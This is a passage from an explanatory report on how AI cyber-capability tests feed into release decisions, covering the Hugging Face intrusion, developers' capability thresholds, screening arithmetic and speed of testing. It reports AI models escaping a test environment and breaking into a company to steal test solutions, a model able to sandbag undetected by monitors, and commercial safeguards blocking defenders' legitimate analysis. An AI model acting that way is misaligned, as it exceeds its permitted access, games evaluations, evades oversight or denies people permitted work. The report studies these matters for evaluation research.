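Even a reliable measure of how many flaws are found would be a poor measure of harm, because the companies in Epoch AI's count were looking for flaws in order to fix them. A rise in disclosures could mean that attackers will soon find more flaws too, or that fewer are left for them to find.

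### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's production systems and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets, and it didn't know which AI model was responsible.

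Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the attacker as a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it had been testing on ExploitGym with their refusals reduced. The models had no direct internet access, but they used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, then broke in and took the solutions. The prototype was not Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra had no part in the intrusion.

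OpenAI argues that the incident shows abilities measured on long simulated attacks also apply in the real world. That is hard to dispute for these models, which got into a working company's systems without its source code and without anyone choosing the target for them. Stealing the ExploitGym solutions took considerable hacking skill, but using them would make a score on the test useless as a measure of writing exploits.

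The incident is much weaker evidence about the other parts of the harm formula. One success doesn't give a success rate without a count of failed attempts. The incident is also little help in predicting how often criminals will do the same, because nobody intended this attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The damage was limited partly because the defenders noticed the attack and stopped it.

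Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it had to switch to an open-weight model. Safeguards that lower P(success) for attackers can therefore raise the harm per success if they slow down the people trying to contain an attack.

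### Why no one has correlated scores with harm

The most direct way to check a cyber test would be to compare many models' scores with the harm attackers have done using each model. No one appears to have published such a comparison, and the Hugging Face case shows one reason. The victim had a detailed record of the attack but still couldn't identify the model. It learned which model was used because OpenAI investigated and came forward, which a criminal wouldn't do.

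Information about ordinary attacks is even scarcer. Murray and colleagues note that attackers mostly reveal their successes, and that victims can report only the attacks they detect and often don't report those. Attackers may also use several models in one operation, which makes it hard to attribute the damage to any one of them. Since a few disasters can account for much of the total damage, a model's place on the list could depend on a single incident.

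Good data might still produce a misleading correlation between test scores and attacks, because developers guard their most capable models most closely. Suppose a model that scores 40 percent on an exploit test is free to download and criminals use it in 1,000 attacks, while a model that scores 90 percent is available only to vetted defenders and criminals never use it. The higher score would be correlated with less harm, but releasing the stronger model to everyone could still be a disaster. A fair comparison would have to account for how many people can use each model, what safeguards it has, and how well the victims were protected.

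AI companies could start by measuring misuse, without measuring harm. They could apply one fixed detection method to a random sample of old and new activity and report the rate of serious misuse per million users for each model. This would remove much of the bias caused by detection improving over time. The companies would still miss attackers who use open-weight models, and they would seldom learn whether an attack worked. To fill these gaps, firms that investigate break-ins would need to routinely record whether attackers used AI and at which stages.

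## How the scores enter release decisions

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can know how much harm it will do. Most of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or withhold the model. Test scores affect the decision mainly as evidence of whether the model has reached a threshold.

### What the thresholds name

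The Frontier Model Forum has collected its members' cyber thresholds. The table quotes briefly from some of them and lists the construct each seems to name.

| Developer and level | Key wording | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" for "a moderately skilled actor" | Human uplift |
| Anthropic (policy since rewritten) | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Human uplift or autonomous ability |
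| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Uplift, tied to expected harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected company network | Autonomous ability |
| Microsoft, High | "meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" | Human uplift |
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks | Mostly autonomous ability |
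| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Autonomous ability |

The collection doesn't cover xAI. Microsoft's Low is the only level in the collection that describes knowledge. It applies to a model that can answer questions about cyber threats but "cannot meaningfully plan or execute a cyberattack". A quiz score therefore can't show directly that a model has crossed any of the thresholds in the table.

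The Forum acknowledges that developers have to decide for themselves how much uplift is "significant" or "material". It also points out that the frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled attackers, who could do the most harm.

A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's High level depends on automation, although AI might help human attackers enormously before it can automate their work. Yu and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since most people with an agent reached an internal network that the agent didn't reach alone. The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, now includes human uplift too, describing much the same level as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

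### Which tests developers accept as evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of every covered model before release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a new capability level. Slower "deep dives", such as outside studies or attacks by human experts, check the automated results. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

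OpenAI did not include a knowledge quiz in its cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra. It used exploit benchmarks, reverse-engineering tasks, long attacks supervised by its own experts, and Irregular's tests. Multiple-choice questions still count in its biology assessment. In one virology test, the model must pick every true statement from a list, and the indicative threshold is 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56 percent. The reason for the difference between the two fields is probably practical, since a company can let a model attack a practice server but can't let it make a virus.

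Meta still reports WMDP-Cyber. Its assessment of Code World Model combined the quiz with three hands-on tests, and Meta rated the overall risk "moderate" because the model did about as well as, or worse than, models that anyone could already download. In this comparison, the quiz only has to help show that the new model doesn't know much more than those models. The comparison is a sensible way to judge whether one more release adds to the risk, but it doesn't show how far the model is from Cyber 1, since Meta didn't test it on a realistic company network.

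Amazon assessed Nova Premier with quizzes, CTF tasks and tests by its own security teams. According to Krishna and colleagues, these teams tried to get the model to help write malware that evades detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. Amazon judged the model safe to release after its quiz scores had risen but its CTF score hadn't, so better knowledge alone had little influence on that particular decision.

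The Forum lists the cyber benchmarks its members cite. Amazon cites the quizzes CyberMetric and CTIBench, and Microsoft cites SecBench. WMDP-Cyber is not on the list, although Meta uses it. In a separate list of published tests, the Forum records a knowledge benchmark for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only CTF exercises for the later Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds in areas including chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each one. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving the tests open avoids tying a decision to a benchmark that may saturate within months, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic also warns that companies may disagree widely about what counts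 as a good assessment.

The Forum advises basing decisions on cumulative evidence from several tests, because no single result is likely to be decisive. It suggests checking whether a model does much better than existing tools at planning attacks, finding new exploits, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges, and attacking a hardened target by itself. It doesn't know what combination of results would be enough.

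More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests misses 20 percent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, all three will miss less than 1 percent of those models. If every miss happens because the model refuses to cooperate, the three together still miss 20 percent.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

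The strongest evidence came from the long attacks that OpenAI's experts supervised. Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox. It also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account, all within 12 hours. In OpenAI's new internal test of 22 targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, compared with six for Sol.

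These results leave little doubt that Astra can attack well-defended software without help. It is less clear that they meet the threshold's requirement of "many". The experts' tests covered one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But browsers and operating systems get far more security attention than most software, so a model that can break them can probably break much other software too. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable, and Astra's later success on Zero Energy supports it, but OpenAI had to rely on judgement as well as the scores to reach it.

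Because of the earlier statement, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the definition of Critical may change.

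### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A single genuine success on a hard task, such as breaking into a hardened browser, is enough to show that a model has the ability. Evaluators still have to check that the success was genuine. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, for example, early versions of a model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name.

A failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model has it, a thorough test would reveal it 90 percent of the time, and a hasty test only 30 percent of the time. The chance that the model has the ability falls to 9 percent (0.05 / 0.55) if it fails the thorough test, but only to 41 percent (0.35 / 0.85) if it fails the hasty one.

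Many tests have been less thorough than their designers wanted. In 2024, Anthropic recorded in its policy change log that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Meta tested Code World Model with only two basic tools and didn't retrain it for attacks. OpenAI's framework recommends such retraining when a company plans to release a model's weights, as Meta did.

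When elicitation is thorough, failing an easy test such as a quiz is more informative than passing it. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. A quiz can help rule out a threshold only while some models still fail it, and hands-on tests may reach the point where models no longer fail them either. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

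### A quiz as the first screen

The error rates in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 200 model versions to check, and 20 of them are dangerous. It gives each one a quiz and sends those that score above a cutoff to more expensive tests. A cutoff of 60 percent flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 40 percent of the safe ones. A cutoff of 80 percent flags 60 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones.

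| Cutoff | Dangerous models sent on | Dangerous models missed | Safe models sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 18 | 2 | 72 |
| 80 percent | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| 60 percent, when every model scores above 85 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

OpenAI wants tests with high recall (they flag most of the dangerous models) and high precision (most of the models they flag are dangerous). The lower cutoff has a recall of 90 percent but a precision of only 20 percent, because 72 of the 90 models it flags are safe. The higher cutoff doubles the precision but misses four times as many dangerous models. The last row is close to the present situation for leading models, where the quiz flags every model, so it misses no dangerous ones but saves no work.

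The more expensive tests are also sometimes wrong. With the lower cutoff, 18 of the original 20 dangerous models go on to these tests. If the tests detect 15 of them, five of the 20 go undetected.

Whether two misses are acceptable depends on what a miss costs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than $1 billion in damage as a severe harm. Suppose each dangerous model that slips through has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, so its expected cost is $10 million. If a full set of further tests costs $100,000 and would catch a dangerous model, it is worth running on any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. With the lower cutoff, 110 models pass the screen and 2 of them (1.8 percent) are dangerous. The company should therefore test those models as well, which makes even this fairly good quiz useless as a screen. If the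 quiz missed only one dangerous model, the figure would be 0.9 percent and the company could narrowly justify skipping the further tests.

### Speed and cost

People who favor quick tests have a strong case against relying on human trials before each release, because models can improve while a trial is running. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on a CTF exercise rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. The RAND trial was still running at the time. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High.

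| Format | Building the test | Running it on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz | More than $200,000 for the whole of WMDP | One automated pass through the questions |
| CTF tasks | Nothing extra for Cybench, which is public | At most 100 hours of attempts in Meta's set-up, which can run side by side |
| Cyber range | Five months for Zero Energy | A median of 15 hours and $168 for each run GPT-6.2 Astra solved |
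| Expert-supervised attack on real software | A lab copy of the software | 41 hours for Astra's browser attack, plus the experts' time |
| Human uplift trial | Suitable challenges and a way to recruit people | September 2025 to January 2026 for RAND |

The costs in the table weaken the case for quizzes more than for quick tests in general. Once a range exists, running an agent on it overnight costs little, and the result is much closer than a quiz score to what the autonomous thresholds describe. Building a new range is expensive, but so was writing WMDP, and both can saturate.

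Quick tests can also be rushed. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late because its staff wanted more time for elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six months to avoid rushing.

The opposing argument is that an agent's score measures something narrower than what the thresholds at Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft concern, which is how much a person gains from a model. A trial of last year's models can still show whether novices tend to waste good advice, and that tendency may change more slowly than the models do.

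OpenAI's handling of biology shows one way to use both quick and slow tests. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four quick tests, so OpenAI treats it as High for now and says that laboratory studies with people may later change the conclusion. Acting first and checking later works well when the quick test errs on the side of caution, but badly when it wrongly clears a model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can restrict it once a trial reveals the problem. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the case for waiting for slower tests is strongest for open-weight releases.

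### When decisions depend on a score

A score threshold gives developers a reason to lower the score rather than the danger. A company that had to stay below 80 percent on a test could train its model to refuse that type of question, and the model would meet the limit without losing any of its cyber knowledge.

Ordinary safety training can lower a model's score without anyone intending it. One of OpenAI's biology quizzes has 60 unpublished questions and an indicative threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. Reporting only the lower score would have reassured readers without good reason, and they might have mistaken the higher score, reported alone, for a gain in the model's knowledge of biology.

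A model could also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to sandbag, the model could underperform without its monitors detecting it. This makes a low score weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that Astra lowered its real scores. The *Preparedness Framework* suggests using either elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

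Cautious release decisions can hinder people who aren't attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including defensive security work, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.
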